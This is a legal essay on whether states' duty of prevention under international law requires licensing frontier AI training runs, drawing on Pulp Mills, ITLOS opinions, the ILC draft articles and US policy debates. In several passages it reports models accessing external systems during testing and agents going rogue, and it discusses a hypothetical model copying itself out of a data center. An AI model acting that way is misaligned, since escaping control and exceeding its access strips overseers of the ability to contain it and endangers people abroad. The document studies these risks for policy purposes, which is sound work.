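# Does a state's duty to prevent harm require it to license frontier AI training?

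## What is a training license, and what is a state's duty to prevent harm?

A training license is permission that a company must get from a public authority before it starts or continues training an artificial intelligence (AI) model above a set size. Governments already require this kind of approval for nuclear reactors and pharmacies, which cannot lawfully operate without it. Lawyers call this rule *prior authorization*. Legislators debating whether to extend it to AI mostly argue about safety, cost and competition at home. International law also matters because states owe one another a duty concerning dangerous activities on their territory, and a model trained in one country can do damage in another. Lehane, chief global affairs officer at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that failures of the most capable systems could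 have consequences far beyond the country that developed them.

### The duty of prevention

The *duty of prevention* is a state's obligation to try to stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. Two disputes shaped this duty. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, smoke from a lead and zinc smelter in British Columbia had damaged forests and crops across the border in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit a use of its territory that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It allowed the plant to keep operating, but set limits on how it did so. In the Corfu Channel case, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known of the mines and should have warned of them, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory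 against the rights of other states.

Canada answered for a smelter that a private company ran, and Albania answered for mines even though the Court never established who had laid them. Both states were responsible for what they had let happen on their own territory. The duty can therefore matter for AI, where private companies do most of the training, because a government cannot defend itself merely by pointing out that the company was not part of the state.

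The duty is an *obligation of conduct*, which means that the state must make a proper effort but does not have to guarantee an outcome. A doctor has the same kind of duty to a patient. She must treat the patient with care, but she has not necessarily done wrong if the patient dies. The duty is framed this way because no government can promise that a chemical plant will never leak into a shared river. If the law demanded that promise, the only safe course would be to forbid the plant.

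*Due diligence* is the standard of care by which a court or tribunal decides whether a state's effort to prevent harm was good enough. The court or tribunal considers what the state did in light of what the government knew or ought to have known, how likely and how grave the harm was, and what the government could have done about it. States must take more care when the danger is greater, so a state that applies only ordinary safety rules to a sawmill may need resident inspectors at an explosives factory. In the Pulp Mills judgment of 2010, the International Court of Justice described the required effort as adopting appropriate rules and measures and being vigilant in enforcing them. An AI system's harm to people abroad therefore does not by itself put the home state in breach. Someone has to show that the state's rules, or its enforcement of them, were inadequate for the risk.

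### Training runs and compute thresholds

A *training run* is the computation that turns an untrained network into a working model. The network consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A program feeds the network text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the prediction more accurate. It repeats this for weeks or months. Developers then usually train the model further on narrower tasks, including some that involve using software tools. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time.

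The amount of arithmetic in the main phase is easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the network makes its guess and about four more when the program works out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or slightly over 10^25 operations. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take some 800 years over it. Ten thousand such chips would take about a month.

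A *compute threshold* is a number of training operations above which a rule applies. The most common figures are 10^25 and 10^26. One bill in the US House of Representatives would start at 10^25 and let the responsible secretary adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Such a threshold is convenient because a developer knows before training starts whether it will cross the line. A run of this size is also hard to hide because it needs so many chips in one place or under one company's control.

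A compute threshold measures how much computation went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. As methods improve, developers can train increasingly capable models without reaching a fixed threshold, while a very large run may still produce a harmless model. Some governments and companies therefore prefer thresholds based on what a model can do. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Lehane also asks for "capability-based" national regulation.

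But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A capability threshold works for decisions about release and, with some effort, for decisions during training, when there is at least a partly trained model to test. A training license applies before training starts, so it has to rest on compute or on a forecast from the developer's earlier models.

### Where a government can step in

Before training, an authority has no model to examine, but it can look at the planned size of the run, the security of the data center, the developer's record and its plans for testing. During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model at intervals, and an authority could ask for tests on those copies before the run continues. Once training ends, the finished model can be tested thoroughly. The evidence is best after release, because thousands or millions of people are using the system, but by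 then harm may have occurred. If the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, it can no longer withdraw them.

The line between training and release is also blurred, because companies use new models internally before any customer sees them. Lehane describes an OpenAI rule that required a model called Astra to pass an evaluation before it could be used more widely inside the company. A law that applies only at release would not cover this internal use. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a federal framework proposed in June, OpenAI accepts that evaluations tied to deployment may not give governments enough insight, and asks for periodic outside assessments that also cover highly capable models in internal use.

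A *training license* is permission that a developer must obtain before it starts training a model, much as a builder needs a permit before breaking ground. The authority reviews the developer's plans first and can attach conditions, such as an inspection once training is under way. *Deployment approval* is prior authorization to release a model that a developer has already trained. *Registration* requires the developer to notify the authority before training starts, but not to wait for a reply. An *audit* is an outsider's check on whether the developer keeps to the rules. It produces a report but does not itself halt use of the model. A *stop power* is an authority's legal power to suspend training or use that is already under way.

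In practice, these controls differ in what happens if the authority does nothing. The company must wait under a training license or deployment approval, but may go ahead under registration or a stop power. To use a stop power, the authority has to notice a problem, reach a decision and enforce it while the computers are running.

Some proposals that sound strict are fairly mild by that test. OpenAI's proposal would require developers of the most capable models to undergo an evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. But CAISI would recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments", and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. This is not deployment approval, because developers would not need CAISI's consent to release a model. A company's own promise to halt is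 not a stop power either. Lehane writes that OpenAI will slow or stop the development of systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but that leaves the decision with the company.

*Replication capability* bears directly on whether to license training or deployment. It is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running without human help. A model with this ability could, in principle, put copies beyond its developer's reach during testing, and refusing to approve deployment would then be too late to contain them. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that models from several developers have already accessed external systems during testing. This falls far short of replication, but it shows that problems can occur before release.

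### "Licensing" in American politics, 2023 to 2026

The idea entered mainstream politics on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, particularly those whose capabilities could pose significant risks (Fortune, 2025). According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators of both parties, including Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a federal agency at the hearing, and some speakers wanted an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

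It was already unclear whether the agency would license training, approve deployment, or do both. Altman told Senator John Kennedy that the agency should be one that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to a rough transcript of their exchange, Hygonews' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*. The word "effort" seems broad enough to include training, but his example of a safety test, whether a model can replicate itself, was to be run before deployment.

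Two years later Altman told senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew (2025) reported. The hearing had by then turned to the race with other countries. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) of the White House text states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. "Development" covers training, so the disclaimer applies to training licenses as well as deployment approval. But it is narrower than press summaries suggest, because it only denies officials this power under that section of the order and does not stop Congress from creating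 such a power.

Critics nonetheless called the result licensing. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary from the same month, describes the order as a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". It cites the administration's decision to revoke public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and OpenAI's limiting of GPT 5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also used the word "licensing" for an administration framework that was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If Hyperdimensional's description is right, the government was exercising something close to deployment approval and a stop power, without a clear public rule for either. Both of its examples involve models that already existed,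 and neither shows officials deciding whether a company might train one.

In much of the public debate, people also say "licensing" when they mean deployment approval. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests, as in aviation safety, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's paper. This combines deployment approval with a stop power. It goes well beyond what OpenAI accepts, but a developer could still start a training run of any size without permission. An argument for Anthropic's plan may therefore give no support to a training license, because the strongest evidence in a release decision, the tested behavior of the finished model, does not exist before training.

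By the autumn of 2026 opinion had moved again, in several directions. OpenAI now wanted binding national rules, after incidents in which its own AI agents had, in Reuters' words, gone rogue. Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but not for a license. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require government authorization to develop advanced models and approval before deployment, and would create a power to have dangerous systems disconnected, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. They agree that AI needs guardrails but disagree about licensing, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, and any bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and could be vetoed by the president. Late that month, Tam's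 *United States* listed bipartisan proposals for audits, evaluations before deployment and shutdown mechanisms, none of which had become law.

American politics may therefore produce a training license, some weaker control, or nothing for years. Under international law, a state cannot excuse a breach of the duty of prevention by pleading that its legislature was deadlocked. The duty does not stop a government from licensing training, because states have wide freedom to regulate companies on their own territory. It is less clear whether the duty obliges a state to require a license for training runs above a high compute threshold, or lets it rely instead on audits, deployment approval or a stop power. If a license is required, a state that relies only on those other controls is in breach, however conscientiously it applies them. If the duty leaves the choice of means open, a neighboring state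 can complain that the controls are too weak for the risk, but not simply that there is no license.

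## What does "appropriate rules and measures" demand of a state?

The phrase "appropriate rules and measures" comes from the International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*. The judgment shows in detail how the Court tests one country's regulation of a private company when another country fears the consequences. Because the case concerned a factory on a river, it does not directly settle what a government owes its neighbors when a company trains an AI model.

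### Two mills on a shared river

In 1975 Argentina and Uruguay signed a treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, on how to share the river that forms a border between them. The treaty created a joint commission, known by its Spanish acronym CARU, which sets water-quality standards and reviews works that could affect the river. Article 41 requires each country to prevent pollution by prescribing appropriate rules and adopting appropriate measures.

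Two companies planned to build pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank near Fray Bentos. The Spanish company ENCE obtained an initial environmental authorization in October 2003 but abandoned the site in 2006 after doing little more than clearing the ground. The Finnish company Botnia obtained its authorization in February 2005 and built its mill, Orion, which began operating in November 2007.

After Botnia's first permit, Uruguay separately authorized the clearing of the site, a port, the chimney and foundations, the use of river water and finally the start of production. A training license could work similarly, with one approval before the run begins and others at set points during it.

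Argentina sued Uruguay in May 2006, alleging that Uruguay had bypassed the treaty's consultation steps and that the Orion mill was polluting the river because Uruguay had not regulated it properly. Argentina wanted the Court to have the mill dismantled and to order compensation for losses in tourism and agriculture. Uruguay asked the Court to reject the claims and confirm that the mill could keep running.

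### What the Court meant by due diligence

In paragraph 101, the Court traced the duty of prevention to customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, and said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. Argentina had argued that the treaty required Uruguay to achieve a result, but the Court answered in paragraph 187 that a duty to adopt and enforce regulatory or administrative measures is an obligation of conduct.

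Under the formula lawyers now quote from paragraph 197, due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and measures, exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and maintain administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. A state is responsible if someone shows that it failed to act diligently and so did not take all appropriate measures to enforce its rules on an operator.

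In paragraph 197, the Court was interpreting Article 41 of the river treaty, the only treaty over which it had jurisdiction. Article 41 also required both countries to comply with applicable international agreements and to take account of guidelines from international technical bodies, which gave the word "appropriate" some content. No treaty gives it similar content for frontier training runs, so a court applying the same formula to AI would have to decide more for itself.

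### How the Court tested Uruguay's rules

The International Court of Justice needed a standard for judging the mill's discharges. CARU had limited only a few kinds of discharge, such as oils and greases, and had left the rest to each country. For the disputed substances, the Court therefore used Uruguay's water-quality decree and the conditions in Botnia's permit. These detailed national rules helped Uruguay because it could point to numerical limits that the mill had to meet and usually did. A government without comparable rules for AI developers could not defend itself this way.

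The Court also said that due diligence entails careful consideration of a plant's technology. It checked the mill against a 2001 European Commission document on the best available techniques for making pulp, which both countries accepted as the industry standard, and found no evidence that the mill fell short. The Court did not require a third stage of wastewater treatment, which Argentina had wanted. Uruguay had conceded that this was feasible but argued that it would use more energy and chemicals and produce more sludge.

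Opponents of a mandatory training license can cite that part of the case, because a neighbor does not prove a state's rules inadequate just by pointing to a stricter measure the state could have adopted. This argument is limited, though, because Uruguay's mill already met a demanding standard that both sides recognized, and rival governments have no equivalent standard for training frontier models safely.

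Phosphorus was a harder issue for Uruguay because it feeds algae and the river already contained too much of it. Neither CARU nor Argentina had set a limit, so the Court again used Uruguay's limits of 5 milligrams per liter for factory discharges and 0.025 for river water in uses such as drinking and bathing. The mill's discharge averaged 0.59 in 2008, well within the first limit, but the river exceeded the second. By Uruguay's undisputed figures, the mill added about 15 tonnes a year to a river that received some 19,000, or less than 0.1 percent. Uruguay's permit also required Botnia to compensate for its additions, and the company later made an agreement with the state water utility on treating the town's sewage. For these reasons the Court found no breach.

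### Enforcement and monitoring

To assess vigilance, the Court looked at how the mill operated. In January 2008 a test found 13 milligrams per liter of adsorbable organic halogens, a group of compounds that regulators use to track pollution from pulp mills. The limit was 6, but the permit allowed the company to average its results over a year, and the Court saw no convincing evidence that the high reading was more than an isolated episode. One violation by a company therefore did not prove that its government had enforced the rules poorly.

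That tolerance makes sense for a river, which dilutes a brief excess of pollution. It is harder to justify for AI if the feared event is a model copying itself out of a data center, because one escape could cause the harm and a year without incident would not offset it. The Court recalled an earlier judgment that called for vigilance and prevention because environmental damage is often irreversible. The same reasoning supports stricter enforcement for a training run that could cause lasting harm in a single incident.

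The third part of the formula, administrative control, depended mostly on monitoring. Uruguay's environmental agency tested the river at 16 sites, independently of Botnia. The company tested at four sites and reported its results to the agency, while the water utility sampled at the intake for the town's drinking water. Scientists from two Argentine universities tested the river at ten sites. The Court relied mainly on the data from these programs and gave less weight to the conflicting interpretations of the data by each side's experts.

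Several of Argentina's claims failed on this evidence. It said that dissolved oxygen had dropped to 3.8 milligrams per liter, below CARU's minimum of 5.6. But the figure came from a Uruguayan report on "oxidabilidad", which Uruguay said meant the water's demand for oxygen, and the Court found nothing to show that the term meant dissolved oxygen. Argentina also blamed the mill for an algal bloom in February 2009. Both countries agreed that warm weather, slow or reversed flow and high nutrient levels encourage algae, and the Court was not satisfied that the mill had caused the bloom.

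The Court held that Argentina had to prove its case. Argentina had argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay should have to show that the mill was harmless. The Court replied that precaution might help to interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. It found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to show due diligence, and decided by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its substantive duties. In a joint dissent, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued that the Court should have consulted its own experts on such technical evidence.

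A state complaining about AI would find the burden even heavier. Argentina complained that Uruguay had better access to the evidence, but the Court was not persuaded, partly because Argentina had collected so much data itself. A state could not collect comparable data on a training run in another country, so it would depend on what the developer published and what the developer's home state disclosed. The Court expects a state to cooperate by providing relevant evidence it holds, but a government that never asked developers for information would have little to provide. Licensing records would give both sides some evidence to argue from, although mandatory registration and reporting could produce much of the same information.

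### The duty to assess the impact first

Paragraph 204 of the judgment comes closest to setting a specific requirement that applies before an activity starts. The International Court of Justice held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects, where a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, in particular to a shared resource. It added that a state planning works liable to affect the river would fail to exercise due diligence if it made no such assessment.

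In paragraph 205 the Court found that neither the river treaty nor general international law specified what an assessment must contain. It largely left each state to decide this in its legislation or in the authorization process for the project, considering the project's nature and size, its likely harm and the need for due diligence. The assessment had to come before the project went ahead. Once operations began, the project's effects had to be monitored continuously, if necessary for the life of the project.

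Argentina tested the limits of this freedom. It said Uruguay's assessment had ignored alternative sites, but the evidence showed that Botnia had evaluated four locations before choosing Fray Bentos. Argentina also claimed that international law required consultation with the affected population. The Court found no such obligation in the documents Argentina relied on, and noted that Uruguay had consulted people on both banks of the river.

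For AI, an assessment before training could describe the planned run, the data center's security, the results of tests on earlier models and the points at which testing would resume. But the assessment duty does not automatically extend from river pollution to AI. In a 2015 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court said that the principle behind the duty covers proposed activities generally, including non-industrial ones, but that case also concerned environmental harm. Someone would have to persuade a court that damage caused by an AI model, such as an attack on another country's hospitals or power grid, calls for the same precaution.

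Even then, a state could require the developer to file an assessment under a registration rule instead of a licensing rule. But the holding does count against a government that learns of a dangerous training run only after the run has ended, because by then it is too late for an advance assessment.

### Why Uruguay still lost on procedure

The river treaty required a country planning any project that might affect the water to inform CARU, which had 30 days to give a preliminary view on whether the project might significantly damage the other country. If CARU thought it might, or could not decide, the planning country had to notify its neighbor, which had 180 days to respond. If the neighbor objected, the two countries had up to 180 days to negotiate.

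Uruguay did not follow this sequence for either mill. Before issuing the initial authorizations, it sent CARU only a public summary of the ENCE assessment and no documents about the Orion mill. Argentina received the full assessments only after the authorizations were granted. The Orion files arrived between August 2005 and January 2006, at least six months after the February 2005 authorization. Uruguay also allowed construction while the two governments were still negotiating.

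By thirteen votes to one, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to inform, notify and negotiate. Uruguay pointed out that the companies had told CARU, the river commission, about their plans, but the Court answered that information from a company could not replace information that the treaty required from the state. Uruguay also could not rely on having followed its own permit law, because a state may not use domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

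The Court rejected Argentina's argument that a breach of procedure automatically meant a breach of the duty to protect the river. It accepted that both kinds of duty served prevention, but held that a state answers for each separately and can breach one without breaching the other. Argentina therefore received a formal declaration that Uruguay had acted unlawfully, but no compensation, and the mill stayed open. The treaty gave neither country a veto, so Uruguay had been free to proceed at its own risk once negotiations failed in February 2006.

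A state can therefore break international law by how it approves a project, even if nobody proves damage. But the detailed timetable came from the river treaty, and countries hosting AI developers have no comparable treaty with the rest of the world. If a government licensed training without telling anyone abroad, the judgment alone would not show that it had broken a duty to notify.

### A country that already had permits

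Uruguay's environmental impact rules of 1994 let the housing and environment ministry grant an initial authorization if a project's harmful effects stayed within acceptable limits. Argentina objected that Uruguay had used this power too early and on the basis of poor studies. Neither side asked the Court to consider a situation in which Botnia could have built its mill without permission, so the Court never decided whether a state without a permit system fails to adopt "appropriate rules and measures."

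Some of the Court's reasoning still helps the case for licensing. The Court used the conditions of Botnia's permit to judge the mill's discharges, and it treated the authorization process as one place where a state could set the content of an impact assessment. It also held that Uruguay was obliged "not to authorize such work" during the consultation procedure. A state can hardly meet that obligation without some legal means of stopping the company from proceeding.

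The opposing argument is that the Court was describing the system in the case before it. Paragraph 197 refers to rules, enforcement and administrative control, with monitoring as its example of control, but does not mention permits. If the Court had wanted to make permits a condition of due diligence, it would have said so, as it did with the impact assessment.

The case is therefore weak authority for a mandatory license. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities contain a rule on prior authorization, but Uruguay quoted the articles for a different point, and the Court did not discuss the rule.

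### How later rulings raised the standard

Pulp mills were a familiar technology with published standards. Later tribunals considered activities whose harm could be far greater or harder to predict, and explained more fully how due diligence changes with the risk. They did so in advisory opinions, which answer a legal question without deciding a dispute between states. These opinions generally do not bind states, but they are authoritative statements of the law (Cheigh 2024, *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*).

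The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the law of the sea tribunal, gave the first of these opinions in 2011, on states that sponsor companies mining the deep seabed. Building on *Pulp Mills*, the Chamber called due diligence a variable concept. It said that new scientific or technological knowledge can make once-sufficient measures inadequate, and that the standard is stricter for riskier activities. Prospecting for minerals, for example, is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than extracting it.

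Dividing an activity into stages this way could support either side of the debate over licensing AI training, depending on how much of the danger arises before a model is released.

The Chamber also made precaution part of due diligence. A state fails to meet the standard if it disregards plausible indications of risk, even when scientific evidence is insufficient. This is compatible with the ruling on proof in *Pulp Mills*. The complaining state must still prove its facts, and one such fact can be that the other government ignored credible warnings. Reports that AI models have accessed outside systems during testing could be such warnings, even while experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

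The Chamber said that a sponsoring state could not rely solely on a contract with the mining company and had to adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures. It based that conclusion on the treaty rules on seabed mining, so the conclusion does not apply directly to AI. By analogy, though, it counts against a government that relies only on voluntary promises from developers.

In *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024), which concerned greenhouse gas emissions, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that due diligence requires a national system with legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, together with enough vigilance to make the system work. How much a state must do depends on factors including scientific and technological information, relevant international rules and standards, the risk of harm and the urgency involved. The tribunal measured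 risk by both the probability or foreseeability of harm and its severity or magnitude.

The tribunal called the standard for greenhouse gases "stringent" because of the risks of serious and irreversible harm to the sea, according to IISD's summary, *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations Under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change*. The tribunal added that the standard could be even stricter for pollution that crosses borders. The measures required of each state may still vary with its capabilities and resources. *On land and at sea states climate change obligations*, from the law firm Freshfields, notes that states also keep some discretion over which measures are necessary. Licensing would be an administrative procedure, but so would registration combined with inspections, and the tribunal did not rank them.

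In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its own climate opinion, in reply to questions from the UN General Assembly. It held that states must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent harm, as a University of Auckland commentary records, and it too called the standard stringent for climate change. The elements of due diligence that it set out were:

- appropriate measures, including rules and their enforcement
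- scientific and technological information
- relevant international rules and standards
- the different capabilities of states
- a precautionary approach where the evidence is uncertain
- risk assessment, including environmental impact assessment
- notification of and consultation with other states, where the circumstances call for it

The last two elements make the procedural duties in *Pulp Mills* part of the general standard. In that 2010 case, Uruguay's duties to notify and consult came from a treaty with one neighbor. Since the 2025 opinion, a state can argue more strongly that due diligence itself can require another government to share information about a dangerous project, although the Court was again addressing environmental harm.

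Scientific agreement made it easier for the Court to apply a stringent standard to climate change. The Court relied mainly on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the participants accepted as the best available science, and described climate change as an "urgent and existential threat". A claimant in an AI case could not count on similar agreement. The claimant could argue that a small probability of an extremely severe outcome is still a serious risk, because risk depends on both severity and probability. But the claimant would need evidence for that probability, and the home state would call experts who put it close to zero.

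Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, reports that the two climate opinions and a third from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights all treat due diligence as an objective standard. A government's sincere belief that it has done enough is therefore no defense. What is required also depends on a state's capability, so the countries with the largest AI developers have a weak case for leniency. The United States, which runs classified tests of frontier models, could hardly claim to lack the expertise to examine what its companies are building.

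## When does international law require prior authorization, and does that reach AI training?

*Pulp Mills* left open whether a state must run a permit system. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies international law and proposes new rules, had already called on states to require prior authorization for hazardous activities, in Article 6 of its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. Article 6 is the strongest text that supporters of a training license can cite, but the articles are not a treaty, and the Commission limited them to harm with a physical cause.

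### What Article 6 requires

The duty falls on the "state of origin", the state where the activity takes place or which otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it. Under Article 6 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), that state must require its prior authorization for any activity within the scope of the articles, any major change in such an activity, and any plan that could turn a harmless activity into a hazardous one. The requirement also covers activities that began before the state introduced it, and the state must review permits it has already issued. If an operator breaks the terms of its authorization, the state must take appropriate action, which may include withdrawing the authorization.

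Applied to AI, these rules would cover a training run after it started as well as before. Suppose a developer trains a model on text alone and then plans further training in which the model operates computers connected to the internet. If only the later stage endangered other countries, the developer would need approval for the change. A state could not simply exempt runs that were under way when its law came into force. Article 6 would also require the state to have the power to withdraw permission during a run.

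Article 6 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) lets each state choose the form of authorization. A government could therefore issue a general permit with one set of conditions for, say, every training run between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and examine only larger runs one by one. Article 7 would still require the state to base any authorization on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the assessment points to a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the state to notify the countries likely to be affected and to wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. That wait could last longer than the training run. According to the commentary, the notified countries may take part in managing the risk but may not veto the activity.

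The Commission also made prior authorization part of due diligence. Article 3 requires the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm, and the commentary defines those measures as the specific steps in the other articles, which include prior authorization. So under the Commission's scheme, a state that lets a hazardous activity go ahead without approval has not taken all appropriate measures, however good its inspections are. The International Court of Justice did not adopt so strict a rule in *Pulp Mills*.

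### Which activities count as hazardous

An activity falls within the articles if it risks significant harm to persons, property or the environment in another state, even one that does not share a border with the state of origin. "Significant" means more than "detectable" but need not mean "serious" or "substantial". The Commission measured risk by combining the probability of an accident with its magnitude. It expressly included activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which it called *ultrahazardous*.

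Training an advanced model that might escape its developer's control would fit the description of an ultrahazardous activity, if the evidence supports that fear. The test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a developer's confidence in its own model would not be decisive. A state is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but it must keep looking for hazardous activities under its jurisdiction, including ones that once seemed safe. The Commission gave the example of a sound reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and added that new scientific knowledge can have the same effect. States may therefore need to reassess training runs that looked harmless a few years ago.

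The Commission considered attaching a list of hazardous activities but decided against it, because any list would be incomplete and technology would soon outdate it. A state therefore cannot use AI's absence from a list as an excuse. The Commission also reasoned that, apart from certain ultrahazardous activities such as nuclear ones, danger depends mainly on the particular application, its context and the manner of operation. This reason is less helpful to supporters of a training license, because a developer could argue that training in a sealed data center endangers nobody abroad and that the hazardous activity begins when someone connects or releases the model. Article 6 would then require approval for deployment but not for training. The argument is weaker if the model uses networked tools during training or can replicate itself before training ends.

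Authorization is also complicated when a company from one country trains a model in another. The Commission treated territory as the dominant basis of jurisdiction, so the country that hosts the data center would normally have to require the license, even if the developer's engineers and headquarters are elsewhere. Developing countries raised a similar problem during the drafting, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), a history by the expert who led the last stage of the work. They objected that a host government may not know the risks of a plant run by a foreign company. They had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal, India, where a US company controlled the chemical plant. A country that rents out land and electricity for AI training could make the same objection, although a license would at least entitle it to ask the company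 for information.

### Is a self-copying model a "physical" danger?

Article 1 limits the articles to activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from a state's monetary, socio-economic or similar policies, such as a rise in interest rates that hurts a neighbor's economy. But its commentary also requires that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm flow from that quality. In the Commission's example, stockpiling weapons may fall within the articles because the explosives could go off by accident, but not because someone might later use the weapons in a war.

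This distinction also helps classify harms from AI. When a criminal group uses a released model to attack a foreign bank, a human decision comes between the training and the harm, as it does when an army fires a stored shell. When a model copies itself out of a data center during training, nobody has chosen to use it against anyone, so the event is closer to a stored shell exploding by accident. Its ability to replicate would be a property of the model, much as explosiveness is a property of the shell.

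The comparison is less convincing on the Commission's requirement of a physical link. Electrical signals carry the copies abroad, and each copy uses storage, processors and power on somebody else's computer, but the same is true of an email attachment. If that were enough, the requirement would exclude almost nothing that happens on a network. A strict judge would require the harm to flow from the data center's physical qualities, such as its heat or its demand for electricity, and a self-copying program would fail that test because it does damage through the instructions it contains. A more generous judge would follow the chain of machine operations from the data center to the injury and treat the whole chain as the required physical link.

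Whether Article 1 applied would depend largely on what the copies did. If they shut down ventilators in a foreign hospital or cut power to a city, they would hurt people and damage equipment, and a court would have good reason to call the consequences physical. If they only occupied foreign servers, the owners would lose computing time and pay for the clean-up, and the claimant state would have to show that these losses added up to significant harm. Copies that spread false stories or disrupted share prices would be hardest to fit within the article.

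The customary duty of prevention may be wider than the articles. In *'Handle with Care'*, a study of due diligence and AI, the international lawyers Coco and Dias (2024) accept that the Commission confined its text to physical effects. But they argue that states have recognized some non-physical harm, such as revenue lost when boundaries are drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. These examples come mostly from UN surveys of liability, which concern the losses a victim can recover. They are therefore weak evidence that a state must license an activity whose only effects are non-physical.

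Coco and Dias also answer the objection that the duty protects only the natural environment. They quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's first rapporteur on the subject, who denied in 1983 that anyone had meant to confine it to ecology. His statement helps bring power grids and hospitals within the duty. But he was writing about "activities involving the physical uses of territory", so it does not resolve the difficulty of applying the duty to software.

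### Does Article 6 bind anyone?

The Commission recommended that states negotiate a convention based on the articles, according to the preamble of the UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006). The Assembly only took note of the articles, and no convention has followed. Article 6 can therefore bind states only if it reflects customary law, which requires a general practice that states follow because they believe they are legally obliged to.

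The International Law Commission's *International liability for injurious consequences of acts not prohibited by international law* (1994) already placed prior authorization first in the chapter on prevention, as Article 11. But the drafting history also contains evidence against a customary rule requiring it. Pemmaraju reports that some members of the Commission, including James Crawford and Bruno Simma, wanted the duty of due diligence to be as specific as possible. Russia, Switzerland, Italy and several other states replied that due diligence was an abstract concept that could be made definite only for a particular activity in a particular context. Given that reply, it is hard to count those states as accepting a single licensing rule for all hazardous activities.

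National practice is also ambiguous. Governments around the world license reactors and explosives factories, but most adopted these licensing laws to protect their own workers and residents. A claimant could cite the laws in support of Article 6. To prove custom, however, it would need evidence that states also thought they owed their neighbors a duty to require licenses.

Courts have used the articles selectively. In its 2011 opinion on deep-seabed mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber used the Commission's commentary to Article 3 to explain due diligence. This lends authority to the Commission's account of the general standard, but the Chamber did not hold that Article 6 is customary international law.

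The duty to assess a project's impact shows how one of the Commission's procedural rules can gain acceptance. The Commission made the assessment part of authorization. Pemmaraju quotes a commentator who called this requirement "a progressive trend in international law", a phrase for rules that are still developing. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said in *Pulp Mills* that general international law may now require an assessment. In 2015, in the joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it found a state in breach for not carrying one out.

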